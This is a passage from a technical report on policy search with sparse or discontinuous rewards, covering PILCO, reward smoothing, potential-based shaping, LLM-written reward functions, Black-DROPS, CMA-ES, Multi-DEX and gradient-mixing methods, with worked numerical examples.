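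Far from the target, the expected reward rises with variance, so the search favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts poorly. With a mean of 1, it keeps rising until the variance reaches 0.94. Running such a policy collects data where the model lacks it. Close to the target, variance lowers the expected reward, so the search favours predictable behaviour. With a mean of 0, the expected reward is 0.93 at a variance of 0.01 but only 0.45 at a variance of 0.25. PILCO therefore explores early and behaves more predictably later, without an explicit exploration bonus.

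Deisenroth and colleagues tested how much this matters by discarding the model's uncertainty and keeping only its average prediction. The success rate on the simulated cart-pole fell from 94.52% to 0%. They explain that random initial actions rarely bring the pole near the target, so the model has to extrapolate. A single extrapolated trajectory is essentially arbitrary and ends up far from the target, where the gradient vanishes.

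The gradient from this source shrinks as the model improves. If the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.01 while the mean is still at 1, the slope drops back to 0.013. The method therefore relies on the predicted states moving closer to the target while the model is still learning. PILCO also treats model uncertainty as fresh noise at every time step, which can understate that uncertainty, as Deisenroth and colleagues note. According to *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016), moment matching also gives the search fewer local optima than sampled rollouts do.

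### A smooth reward whose best policy always misses

The expected value of the quadratic cost common in control engineering also has a closed form, $\mu^2 + S$. Its slope with respect to $\mu$ is $2\mu$ whatever the variance, so it does not flatten out far from the target. But variance always adds to the cost, which removes the incentive to explore. Deisenroth and colleagues also object that a quadratic cost depends mostly on the worst deviation along a predicted trajectory. For the arm, one step at 60 cm from the target costs as much as 900 steps at 2 cm. This makes the gradient less useful early in learning, when predictions are very uncertain.

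The same focus on large errors can make the final policy worse. Suppose the arm's policy can also choose where to aim. In nine runs out of ten the arm stops exactly where it aimed, and in the tenth its brake slips and it stops 20 cm further on. A run succeeds only if the arm stops within 1 cm of the target.

| Reward | Slope at the start (per cm) | Best aiming point | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
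| Quadratic | 120 | 2.0 cm short | 0% |
| Saturating, width 30 cm | 0.009 | 1.7 cm short | 0% |
| Saturating, width 10 cm | 0.000000009 | 0.3 cm short | 90% |
| Success or failure | 0 | anywhere within 1 cm | 90% |

Under the quadratic reward, aiming at the target scores −40 on average, because one run in ten slips and scores −400. Aiming 2 cm short scores −36 on average. A perfect optimiser would therefore always find the policy that aims short. This policy never succeeds, because it misses slightly in every normal run to reduce the large miss in the rare one.

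The slip barely changes a narrow saturating reward, since 20 cm is already far out on the reward's tail. But unless model uncertainty helps, the search has almost no slope to follow at the start. Widening the reward makes the slope easier to find but also makes the reward more sensitive to the slip. For the cart-pole, Deisenroth and colleagues based the width on the length of the pendulum, so that the tip had to rise above horizontal before the cost fell noticeably.

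### Replacing a threshold with a sigmoid

When the natural reward is a threshold, the designer can keep its meaning and soften its edge. Levy and Ermon (2018), in *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators*, write such a reward as 1 when some function $h(s)$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. They replace it with

$$\tilde r_\alpha(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha h(s)}}$$

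where $\alpha$ is the sharpness, the inverse of the temperature used earlier for the sigmoid. As $\alpha$ grows, the smooth reward approaches the threshold at every point except the edge itself, where it stays at one half.

Levy and Ermon support this with two propositions. The first is that for any closed and bounded success region, and any slightly larger region around it, there is a smooth function that equals 1 on the success region and 0 outside the larger one. The second is that there is a sequence of smooth rewards whose optimal policies approach the value of the optimal policy under the original reward. They argue by shrinking the larger region towards the success region, which brings the final states of the best policies under the smooth rewards arbitrarily close to the success region.

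The proof covers only deterministic dynamics and a reward given on the last state. It shows that a suitable sequence exists, but not how sharp the reward must be or whether a gradient search will find the optimal policy. The proof also does not cover the sigmoid, because the sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1.

For a single starting state in that deterministic setting, sharpness hardly matters. The sigmoid rises with $h$, so the final state with the largest $h$ is best at any sharpness, and it is a success if success is possible. Finite sharpness causes problems when a policy has to trade some outcomes against others. Of the two controllers from the start of the report, A always stops 2 cm from the target, while B stops exactly on it in half its runs and 30 cm short in the other half. Only B ever succeeds. With $h = 1 - |d|$, B scores higher than A only if the sharpness $\alpha$ is above about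 0.69 per centimetre, where the slope at the arm's starting point is about $10^{-18}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the slope is a usable 0.0003, but A scores 0.47 and B 0.29.

In practice, smoothing the reward can be harmless. Levy and Ermon trained on smoothed rewards in three of their four control tasks and evaluated performance on the original reward. On the cart-pole, their method needed about a third as many samples as A3C, an established method that does not differentiate the dynamics. A3C did about equally well with smoothed and original rewards, so the gain came from using the dynamics gradient, which the smoothing made possible. They caution that a smooth reward is hard to construct when the state is an image.

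### Goals with an order and a memory

Some tasks cannot be described by a single success region. A robot may have to reach one place, then another, and never exceed a speed limit. *Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for such requirements, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A program can translate a formula into an automaton, a machine with a few discrete states that records how much of the task is complete. The agent receives a reward when the automaton is in an accepting state. This reward matches the specification, but it is very sparse and discontinuous.

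*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) smooths both sources of the jumps. A sigmoid turns each basic condition, such as "the speed is below 10 metres per second", into a probability. The automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities, one per discrete state, which the program updates by matrix multiplication. The reward is proportional to the probability of being in an accepting state. Every step is differentiable, so the program can pass gradients back through both the logic and the simulated physics.

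The experiments used four simulated robots. The cart-pole had to bring the pole's tip to one height and then another, while keeping the cart's speed within a limit and returning repeatedly to a central region. Its automaton had three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition earned a reward. The first-order method SHAC and its variant AHAC, which adapts the length of the stretches of simulation it differentiates through, both reached returns above 0.8 out of 1 within 20 million steps. PPO and SAC are widely used methods that need no gradients from the simulator. PPO failed in one of five runs, and SAC failed in all five, even after 100 million steps. On the one-legged hopper, PPO needed the full 100 million steps to converge. On the two-legged cheetah and the four-legged ant, PPO ended with worse policies than the first-order methods.

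In the most informative test, SHAC and AHAC used the original, discrete reward. Their performance collapsed, mostly to below that of PPO and SAC, and they learned no reasonable policy on the cheetah or the ant. PPO and SAC performed the same with the discrete reward as with the softened one. This is what one would expect if the jumps in the discrete reward were the main obstacle, since they bias only the first-order gradient. However, the reported scores are returns under the softened reward, and these returns only approximate the probability of meeting the specification.

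Bozkurt and colleagues also bound the difference between the softened and the discrete return. With one basic condition, a discount of 0.99 in accepting states and labels that are 99% certain, the bound is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls to 0.01 when labels are 99.99% certain. For several conditions, the proof assumes that the reward is wrong only if all their labels are wrong at once, which is too optimistic for any formula where one wrong label is enough to make the reward wrong.

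Finite sharpness especially affects requirements that must always hold. If the softened label gives a 99.9% probability that the speed is safe at each step, the automaton's probability of "safe so far" falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, even if the robot never breaks the limit. Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that the labels must be exactly 0 or 1 beyond some margin, and rely on the computer to round extreme sigmoid values to 0 or 1.

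### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers can also keep the original reward and add a second one that guides the agent towards it, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that is safe. The designer picks any function $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

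to the reward for each transition from $s$ to $s'$. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this preserves the optimal policy. Over $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes as $T$ grows. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

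With $\Phi = -|d|$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm that never moves from its starting point collects a shaping reward of 0.6 at every step, for a discounted total of 60 over an infinite run. An imaginary arm that jumps straight to the target collects 60 at once and nothing afterwards. All other behaviour also has a discounted total of 60.

A plausible alternative to the potential is a bonus of 1 for every centimetre the arm moves towards the target, with no penalty for moving away. With this bonus, an arm that shuttles between the target and a point 10 cm away, at 5 cm per step, earns 10 every four steps, or 2.5 per step. An arm that stops on the target earns only the success reward of 1 per step, so the best policy is to shuttle forever. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not potential differences.

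*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, apart from rescaling the reward, potential differences are the only transition-based additions that preserve the optimal policy in every environment, though a different addition may still be harmless in a particular one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how researchers extended the idea to potentials that change over time. It also warns that a method for converting any reward into potential form was found to change the optimal policy in some cases.

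*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the identity that shaping lowers each policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy, so shaping does not change the gradient of the expected return with respect to the policy parameters $\theta$. If the expected return is flat in $\theta$ before shaping, it stays flat afterwards, so shaping does not help a search that uses the whole return.

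Shaping mainly helps methods that learn from individual steps, such as those that estimate the value of each state and action, where it works like a better initial guess. A search with short rollouts can also benefit, because the end term does not vanish. For the arm's 50 steps, $\gamma^{50}$ is 0.61, so the shaped return contains $-0.61\,|d_{50}|$, which penalises finishing far from the target. This term gives the search a slope to follow, but it can also change which policy is best. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the rollout guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but it also removes the slope.

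### Rewards written by language models

Writing a good shaping reward takes expertise and many attempts, and researchers have used language models for much of this work. In Eureka (2023), a language model reads the simulator's source code and writes a batch of candidate reward functions. The system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best candidates using a summary of the training statistics. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. Text2Reward, a system from the same period, matched or beat human-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, according to *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025). The approach takes a lot of computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that each revision in a Eureka-style search requires full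 training runs with thousands of gradient updates.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied what goes wrong when a language model writes the reward in a single attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for PPO agents trained in small grid worlds, where the agent has to find a key, open a door or avoid lava. In a second condition, Claude could revise its code up to three times after short training runs, with automatic warnings about likely faults. The success rates below are averages over ten runs.

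| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two tasks, agents did best with no shaping. Generating a reward only once also gave inconsistent results. When Wang and colleagues trained agents in DoorKey-8×8 on every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds, the choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation in success.

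One common fault was "reward flooding". A generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. As with the shuttling arm, the bonus is not a potential difference, so the agent can gain reward overall by going around a loop. The generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

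The benefit of revision is less certain than the table suggests. Much of it came from telling the model about common faults, which a designer can do in the first prompt. When Wang and colleagues put that advice and a full description of the interface in the first prompt, Haiku's single attempts on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 79.2%. With this prompt, revision raised Claude Opus 5 from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor but lowered Haiku from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six comparisons, across three models and two tasks, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

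These results also apply only to searches that do not differentiate the reward. A typical shaping term in the grid worlds is a one-off bonus for picking up the key, which is as useless to a first-order search as the drone's gate bonus. For a first-order search, the prompt would also have to specify smooth terms.

Automatic warnings can lead a language model to make a good reward worse. One warning flagged a high reward with a low success rate as a sign of cheating. The simulated hopper task already has a detailed reward but no definition of success, so its success rate was always recorded as zero. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing useful terms from the reward. The resulting agents reached an average return of 525, while agents trained on the original reward for the same number of episodes reached 882.

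## Can the search do without the reward's gradient?

Smoothing a reward can change which policy is best, and it requires a formula for the reward. A search that never differentiates the reward avoids both problems. It needs many rollouts, but a learned dynamics model can supply them without wearing out a robot.

*Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues, 2017) presents Black-DROPS, a model-based policy search method that needs no gradient of the reward, the policy or the dynamics. Black-DROPS also doesn't need the reward's formula, because it can learn the reward from recorded scores. The paper describes a consensus at the time that model-based policy search was practical only with analytic gradients, the kind PILCO uses, because searching without them would take too much computation.

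### How Black-DROPS works

1. **Collect.** The robot runs an episode of random actions and stores each state, action and reward.
2. **Fit.** As in PILCO, one Gaussian process per state coordinate learns the dynamics. One more learns the reward of each state.
3. **Simulate.** To test a policy, the program draws the next state at random from the distribution that the dynamics model predicts. It draws that state's reward from the reward model in the same way, and carries on to the end of the episode.
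4. **Search.** An optimiser called CMA-ES looks for the policy parameters with the highest simulated return.
5. **Run.** The robot executes the best policy, and the program adds the new data and returns to step 2.

PILCO uses a formula to average the reward over all predicted states. Black-DROPS skips the averaging and treats the return of a single rollout as a noisy measurement of the expected return:

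$$G(\theta) = J(\theta) + N(\theta)$$

Here $N(\theta)$ is noise with mean zero. The program evaluates the reward only at individual states, so the reward can have jumps and if-clauses. The policy can have them too. For example, it can be a machine that switches between a few discrete modes.

### One generation of CMA-ES

*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) as a randomised search that uses only the values of the function it optimises. The search keeps a normal distribution over the policy parameters, with mean $m$, overall step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$. In each generation, it samples candidates from this distribution and moves the distribution towards the best of them.

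The arm on the rail has a success-or-failure reward and two parameters, $\theta_1$ for the push towards the target and $\theta_2$ for braking. Suppose CMA-ES draws six candidates from a distribution with mean (1, 1) and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each parameter, and the program runs each candidate in the model for 50 steps. The returns below are invented for illustration and count the steps spent within the tolerance.

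| Candidate | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 21 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

CMA-ES keeps the best three. Their average, (1.1, 1.67), becomes the new mean, so the next candidates will brake harder. It then updates the covariance matrix:

$$C_{\text{new}} = (1-c)\,C + c\,\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} y_i\, y_i^{\top}, \qquad y_i = \frac{\theta^{(i)} - m}{\sigma}$$

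Each $y_i$ is the step from the old mean to one of the three winners. Hansen suggests a learning rate $c$ of roughly the number of winners divided by the square of the number of parameters, here 3/4. With that rate, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.34 for $\theta_1$ and rises to 0.65 for $\theta_2$, so the search spreads out in the direction that gave better results. The full algorithm also adjusts the step size, gives better candidates more weight and uses the path of the mean over past generations. Variants are still appearing, and *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) provides a framework for them.

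Only the ranking affects the result. The new distribution would be the same if the three winners had scored 2,100, 1.7 and 0.2. The jump at the edge of the tolerance therefore does no harm, as long as some candidates fall within the tolerance.

Noise matters only if it changes which candidates are selected. A wrong selection has a limited effect, because the new mean averages over several candidates and later generations test similar ones again. Black-DROPS also measures the noise by rerunning a few randomly chosen candidates in each generation and counting how far their ranks change. If the ranks change too much, it widens the distribution, because candidates that are further apart usually differ more in their expected return. The search then takes bigger steps through uncertain regions and is less likely to get stuck there.

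This reasoning works best when all candidates are about equally noisy. For example, under the saturating reward with a width of 10 cm, the two controllers from the start of the report differ greatly in noise. Once at rest, A earns 0.98 per step in every run, while B earns 1.00 in half its runs and 0.01 in the other half. A is far better on average, but B still beats it half the time when single rollouts are compared. If the population contains equal numbers of each and CMA-ES keeps the top quarter, it will mostly keep copies of B. Averaging several rollouts per candidate would fix this but bring back the computation that Black-DROPS was designed to avoid.

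### The 2017 experiments

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues compared Black-DROPS with PILCO on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. They ran each method 120 times per task. They also tested versions of Black-DROPS that used only the dynamics model's average prediction and ignored its uncertainty.

| Method | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Black-DROPS, neural network policy | 100% | 93.3% |
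| Black-DROPS, Gaussian process policy | 100% | 90.8% |
| Neural network policy, no model uncertainty | 100% | 90.0% |
| Gaussian process policy, no model uncertainty | 100% | 85.0% |
| PILCO | 89.2% | 92.5% |

On the cart-pole, the gap between 93.3% and 92.5% is one run out of 120. On the pendulum, PILCO failed 13 times and Black-DROPS never did. The two methods needed similar amounts of real data. Both took about three four-second episodes on the pendulum, while on the cart-pole PILCO took four and Black-DROPS took five. Black-DROPS usually ended with a better policy, probably because CMA-ES with restarts searches more widely than a gradient method.

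Ignoring the uncertainty lowered Black-DROPS's success rate by about six percentage points at most, whereas in Deisenroth and colleagues' test of PILCO, the success rate on the cart-pole fell to 0%. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that PILCO needs uncertainty partly to give its reward a slope.

The test with an unknown reward used a real robot arm with four joints. The program could read the joint angles and received a score for each state, but had no formula for it. In ten repetitions, Black-DROPS typically found a working policy within five episodes, including the random one. At ten readings per second, the reward model had 160 scores to learn from before the fifth episode. The version without model uncertainty took about six episodes.

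The hidden score was 1 when the arm's tip was at the goal and fell off exponentially with distance, so it was continuous, with a kink at the goal. The pendulum and cart-pole tasks used PILCO's saturating reward, which is also continuous. So although Black-DROPS accepts discontinuous rewards, these experiments never tested it on one.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Eight cart-pole episodes took around 25 minutes on 12 processor cores. This was still about 1.6 times faster than PILCO, because rollouts can run in parallel. Each episode involved about 64 million queries to the Gaussian processes. With four state coordinates and 40 time steps, that is roughly 400,000 simulated rollouts for every real one. Running those simulated rollouts on a real cart-pole would take more than 18 days.

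### When every candidate scores zero

If all six of the arm's candidates had stopped outside the tolerance, every return would be 0 and the choice of the "best" three would be arbitrary. Hansen notes that when selection is random, the covariance matrix does not change on average. The mean still moves, so CMA-ES becomes a random walk, with steps of about 0.29 per parameter in each generation of this example.

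More rollouts would eventually help if the model were correct, but they may not help in a learned model. If the robot has never received a reward, the reward model has only zeros to learn from and predicts something close to zero everywhere, so another 400,000 rollouts add nothing. Even knowing the reward formula may not help. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2018) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for opening a drawer. Unless the robot has moved the drawer by chance, its dynamics model has no data on how the drawer moves. PILCO and Black-DROPS are both greedy, meaning they only look for a high predicted return, so neither deliberately explores to collect that data.

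### Rewarding novelty as well

Kaushik and colleagues' method, Multi-DEX, gives the search two more things to rank. It scores each candidate policy on three objectives:

- the return that the learned model predicts;
- novelty, meaning how far the predicted trajectory is from those of policies the robot has already run;
- how certain the dynamics model is along that trajectory.

To measure novelty, the program samples the predicted trajectory at ten points in time and joins the states into one long vector $\beta_\theta$. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest vector in an archive $\mathbb{B}$ of earlier policies:

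$$J_{\text{nov}}(\theta) = \min_{\beta \in \mathbb{B}} \lVert \beta_\theta - \beta \rVert^2$$

The archive holds the trajectories that the model predicts for those earlier policies, not the ones the robot followed. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that some policy will push the arm through a wall. The real arm stops at the wall, so the predicted trajectory would always look new if the program compared it with real ones, and the robot would keep trying that policy. Because the archive holds predictions, the trajectory stops looking new after one attempt.

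Multi-DEX treats the three scores as separate objectives instead of adding them together. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II searches for the Pareto set, which is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. The robot then usually runs the member with the highest predicted return, but in 30% or 40% of trials, depending on the task, it runs a random member. If nothing has earned a reward yet, all policies tie on return. The Pareto set then contains the best trade-offs between novelty and certainty, so the robot tries movements that are new but that the model can still predict.

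A fixed weighted sum is simpler but riskier. With weights of 0.4 for novelty and 0.3 for each of the other two objectives, the program never solved one of the two main tasks. Switching at random between several sets of weights worked as well as the Pareto method on that task but less well on the other.

In that first task, a simulated arm with two joints must pass through one region and then reach a goal. The reward is 0 until the arm is within 0.1 of the goal, where it jumps to 0.88. The program isn't given this rule, so it learns the reward with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The forest's predictions are flat with steps between them, so they would give a first-order search no useful gradient, but this does not affect NSGA-II.

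Over 20 repetitions per method, Multi-DEX found good policies in under 100 trials, or about 7 minutes of movement. Black-DROPS did not reach similar rewards in 250 trials, and neither did the methods without a dynamics model in 2,500. The median reward of Black-DROPS and of CMA-ES applied directly to the arm was almost zero.

In the second task, the arm had to open a drawer and return to an upright position. It earned some reward for opening the drawer and more for returning afterwards. Black-DROPS learned to open the drawer quickly but never discovered the return. Multi-DEX solved the whole task in about 200 trials, or 14 minutes.

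The crucial transition in these tasks is rare, which makes it hard to model. In the first task, passing through the region flips a switch in the state, at most once per episode. A Gaussian process trained on all the data would probably treat the flip as noise, so Kaushik and colleagues stored trajectories with and without reward separately and trained the dynamics model on a balanced mixture of the two.

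Novelty guides the search less well as the number of possible movements grows. With a four-joint arm, the drawer task took about 1,000 trials instead of 200. All these experiments were in simulation, and over an hour of trial and error would be hard on a real arm.

### Mixing the two gradients

Ranking discards the reward's slope even where the slope is reliable. Another approach is to calculate both the first-order and the zeroth-order gradient and combine them:

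$$\hat g_\alpha = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0$$

If both estimates are unbiased and independent, the combination has the lowest variance when

$$\alpha = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat g_0]}{\operatorname{Var}[\hat g_0] + \operatorname{Var}[\hat g_1]}$$

This is *inverse-variance weighting*, which Parmas and colleagues used in PIPPS to cope with chaotic dynamics. If the first-order variance is 1 and the zeroth-order variance is 4, then $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the combined variance is 0.8, lower than either alone.

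The program has to measure the variances from samples, and near a jump empirical bias makes the measurements misleading. For the steep sigmoid from earlier, the true variances give an $\alpha$ of about 0.08, but in the many batches that miss the steep part, $\alpha$ usually comes out near 1 and the combined estimate is close to 0. With a true step, the measured first-order variance is always exactly 0, so the program gives all the weight to the first-order estimate, which is wrong.

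#### A limit on disagreement

Suh and colleagues added a safeguard and called the result the α-order gradient. The program calculates $B$, the distance between the two estimates, and $\varepsilon$, a bound that the error of the zeroth-order estimate stays below with high probability. The user sets a tolerance $\gamma$. The program uses the inverse-variance weight only if

$$\varepsilon + \alpha B \le \gamma$$

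and otherwise lowers $\alpha$ to $(\gamma - \varepsilon)/B$. The guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. The combined estimate is at most $\alpha B$ from the zeroth-order one, which is at most $\varepsilon$ from the truth, so the total error is at most $\gamma$. If $\varepsilon$ alone exceeds $\gamma$, there are too few samples to guarantee anything, and the program uses only the zeroth-order gradient.

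In the step example with 100 samples, the first-order estimate is 0 and a typical zeroth-order estimate is 0.242, so $B$ is 0.242. Two standard errors, 0.116, give a rough value for $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.15$, the first-order weight $\alpha$ drops from 1 to 0.14 and the combined estimate is 0.208, which is a usable slope. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the condition holds at $\alpha = 1$, so the search stays stuck. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the first-order gradient gets no weight, even in regions where it would be accurate.

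Choosing $\gamma$ is hard. Onoda and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 100 million when they repeated Suh and colleagues' experiments, and the right value also changed with the number of samples.

#### A test for hidden jumps

Onoda and colleagues proposed a test that needs less tuning, called DDCG (discontinuity detection composite gradient). On a smooth function, if the returns vary a lot between samples, the slopes must either be large on average or vary too. The test checks whether

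$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \;\ge\; 2(1-c)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}[f]}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\lVert \bar g \rVert^2$$

where $\hat v$ is the measured variance of the slopes, $\varepsilon_v$ an allowance for error in it, $\operatorname{Var}[f]$ the variance of the returns, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\bar g$ the average slope. The constant $c$ sets how far the function may depart from a quadratic. If the inequality holds, the program uses inverse-variance weighting. If not, it switches to the zeroth-order gradient.

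For a straight line, the right side is negative and the test passes. For the step reward at $\theta = -1$, every slope is 0, so the left side is 0 (the usual allowance scales with $\hat v$, so it is 0 too). The returns have a variance of 0.134, so with $c = 0.3$ the right side is 0.187. The test fails, and the program correctly stops using the first-order gradient.

DDCG worked with $c = 0.3$ on all of Suh and colleagues' tasks, and values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results in the optimisation tasks. In the tasks with friction and with a paddle bouncing balls, the first-order gradient and plain inverse-variance weighting stalled, while DDCG kept improving. DDCG matched the α-order gradient's final performance on the paddle task and did better with small samples, where the α-order gradient tends to revert to its zeroth-order part.

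This kind of test can detect a jump only if some sample has crossed it. At $\theta = -3$, where most batches of 100 contain no success, both sides of the inequality are usually 0 and the test passes. The zeroth-order gradient is no better in those batches, so passing the test neither helps nor hurts. For a reward that consists only of a success threshold, DDCG can at best match a plain zeroth-order search. Mixing helps when the reward also has smooth terms, like those in the drone race.

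#### Variance or bias?

IVW-H did well on Onoda and colleagues' simulated robots without any check for jumps. It calculates a separate inverse-variance weight for each time step and each component of the action, using the spread across parallel rollouts. The search can then rely on the zeroth-order gradient for a motor command just before a hard landing and on the first-order gradient for the rest of the movement. Because the parallel rollouts are running anyway, this takes about as long as a first-order search.

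With stiffened ground contact, IVW-H earned the highest reward on the four-legged ant and did better than ordinary inverse-variance weighting on the one-legged hopper. GIPPO, an earlier method that combines first-order gradients with PPO, failed on the hopper. The α-order gradient, which uses $\gamma$ to guard against bias, never clearly beat ordinary inverse-variance weighting on either robot for any $\gamma$ from 10 to a million. This suggests that bias was not the main obstacle, because some value of $\gamma$ should otherwise have helped.

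These tests provide little evidence about jumps in the reward. Stiff ground contact is still continuous, and a walking robot touches the ground many times in every rollout. A batch will therefore usually include some of the steep slopes, and the measured variance will be high enough for the program to detect the problem. But a success threshold may lie beyond anything in the batch, in which case the measured variance would not reveal it.

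Their test on the sigmoid is closer to that case because the function being optimised has the steep part. As the temperature fell, plain inverse-variance weighting put too much weight on the first-order gradient, and its error grew. DDCG and the α-order gradient avoided this by switching to the zeroth-order estimate. So for a reward with a threshold, the evidence favours keeping a safeguard, even though the robot experiments did well without one.

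### Comparing the options

| Method | Policy size in tests | Samples | Rewards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO | 1,400 parameters | 3 to 4 real episodes on simple tasks | Known, with a differentiable expected value |
| Black-DROPS | 134 parameters | 3 to 5 real episodes, plus about 400,000 simulated rollouts for each | Known or learned, if candidates score differently |
| Multi-DEX | Networks with 5 to 10 hidden neurons | 100 to 1,000 trials | Sparse or misleading, including jumps |
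| DDCG | 21 parameters | 1,000 simulated rollouts per update on the paddle task | Smooth terms plus jumps that some rollouts cross |
| IVW-H | Neural networks | Many parallel simulated rollouts | Dense, without thresholds |

The samples are not directly comparable, because PILCO, Black-DROPS and Multi-DEX learn their dynamics from little data, while DDCG and IVW-H were tested with unlimited use of a simulator whose dynamics were known.

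The number of policy parameters mainly affects how much computation the search needs. According to Hansen, CMA-ES needs roughly $n^2/\mu$ generations to learn a covariance matrix for $n$ parameters, where $\mu$ is the effective number of winners. That is about 3,000 generations for the 134 parameters of the real arm's policy, with $\mu$ around 6, and about 240,000 for 1,400 parameters, with $\mu$ around 8. CMA-ES can make progress before it has learned the matrix, but without the adaptation that makes it efficient. Estimating a zeroth-order gradient doesn't require learning a covariance matrix, and the bound on the estimate's variance depends on the number of time steps and action components rather than the number of policy parameters.

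The amount of real data that model-based policy search needs depends more on the robot than on the policy. According to the robotics survey by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, the size of the policy has little effect on it, but practical algorithms exist only for fairly small state and action spaces. *Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics* (Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2017) puts the limit at 10 to 15 state and action dimensions combined.

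They got past this limit by starting from an inaccurate simulator, so that the Gaussian processes had to learn only the difference between the simulator and the real robot. A six-legged robot missing one rear leg, with 48 state coordinates, 18 action components and a 36-parameter policy, learned to walk after 16 to 30 seconds of movement. In preliminary simulations without the simulator as a starting point, neither PILCO nor Black-DROPS found a solution after several minutes of movement. The task was to walk forward as fast as possible, so even a clumsy gait could score better than standing still.

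## How is a reward learned from the same data as the dynamics?

Each time the agent acts, it can record a state, an action, the next state and a reward. These records provide data for both the dynamics model and the reward model, and Black-DROPS fitted one extra Gaussian process to them to learn the reward. Neural world models often tie the two models together more closely, which changes how errors spread from one to the other.

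### Two separate regressions

The simplest design trains one network to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Embedding Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a method called MEMB. Both networks take the same state and action as input, and each has its own loss:

$$J_{\text{dyn}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat f(s,a) - s'\rVert^2\big], \qquad J_{\text{rew}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(s,a) - r)^2\big]$$

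"Jointly" here means only that the networks learn from the same transitions. During training, a badly fitted reward model does not affect the dynamics model, or vice versa. In a rollout, errors in the dynamics model affect the predicted reward, but not the other way round. If the dynamics model predicts that the arm will stop at 59.5 cm when it would really stop at 58.5 cm, even a perfect reward model returns 1 instead of 0.

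The reward is usually easier to learn than the dynamics. Timor and colleagues trained a separate network for each on a synthetic control problem. Ten times more data cut the squared error on held-out data by a factor of about 9 for the reward but only 1.3 for the dynamics. One likely reason is that the reward is a single number, while the next state has many coordinates. The true reward in this test was a small, continuous neural network, so the result may not hold for a reward with a success threshold.

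The separate design is still in use. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), a diffusion model generates the next observation, and a separate ensemble predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. The agent trains on the ensemble's average prediction.

### One internal state with several heads

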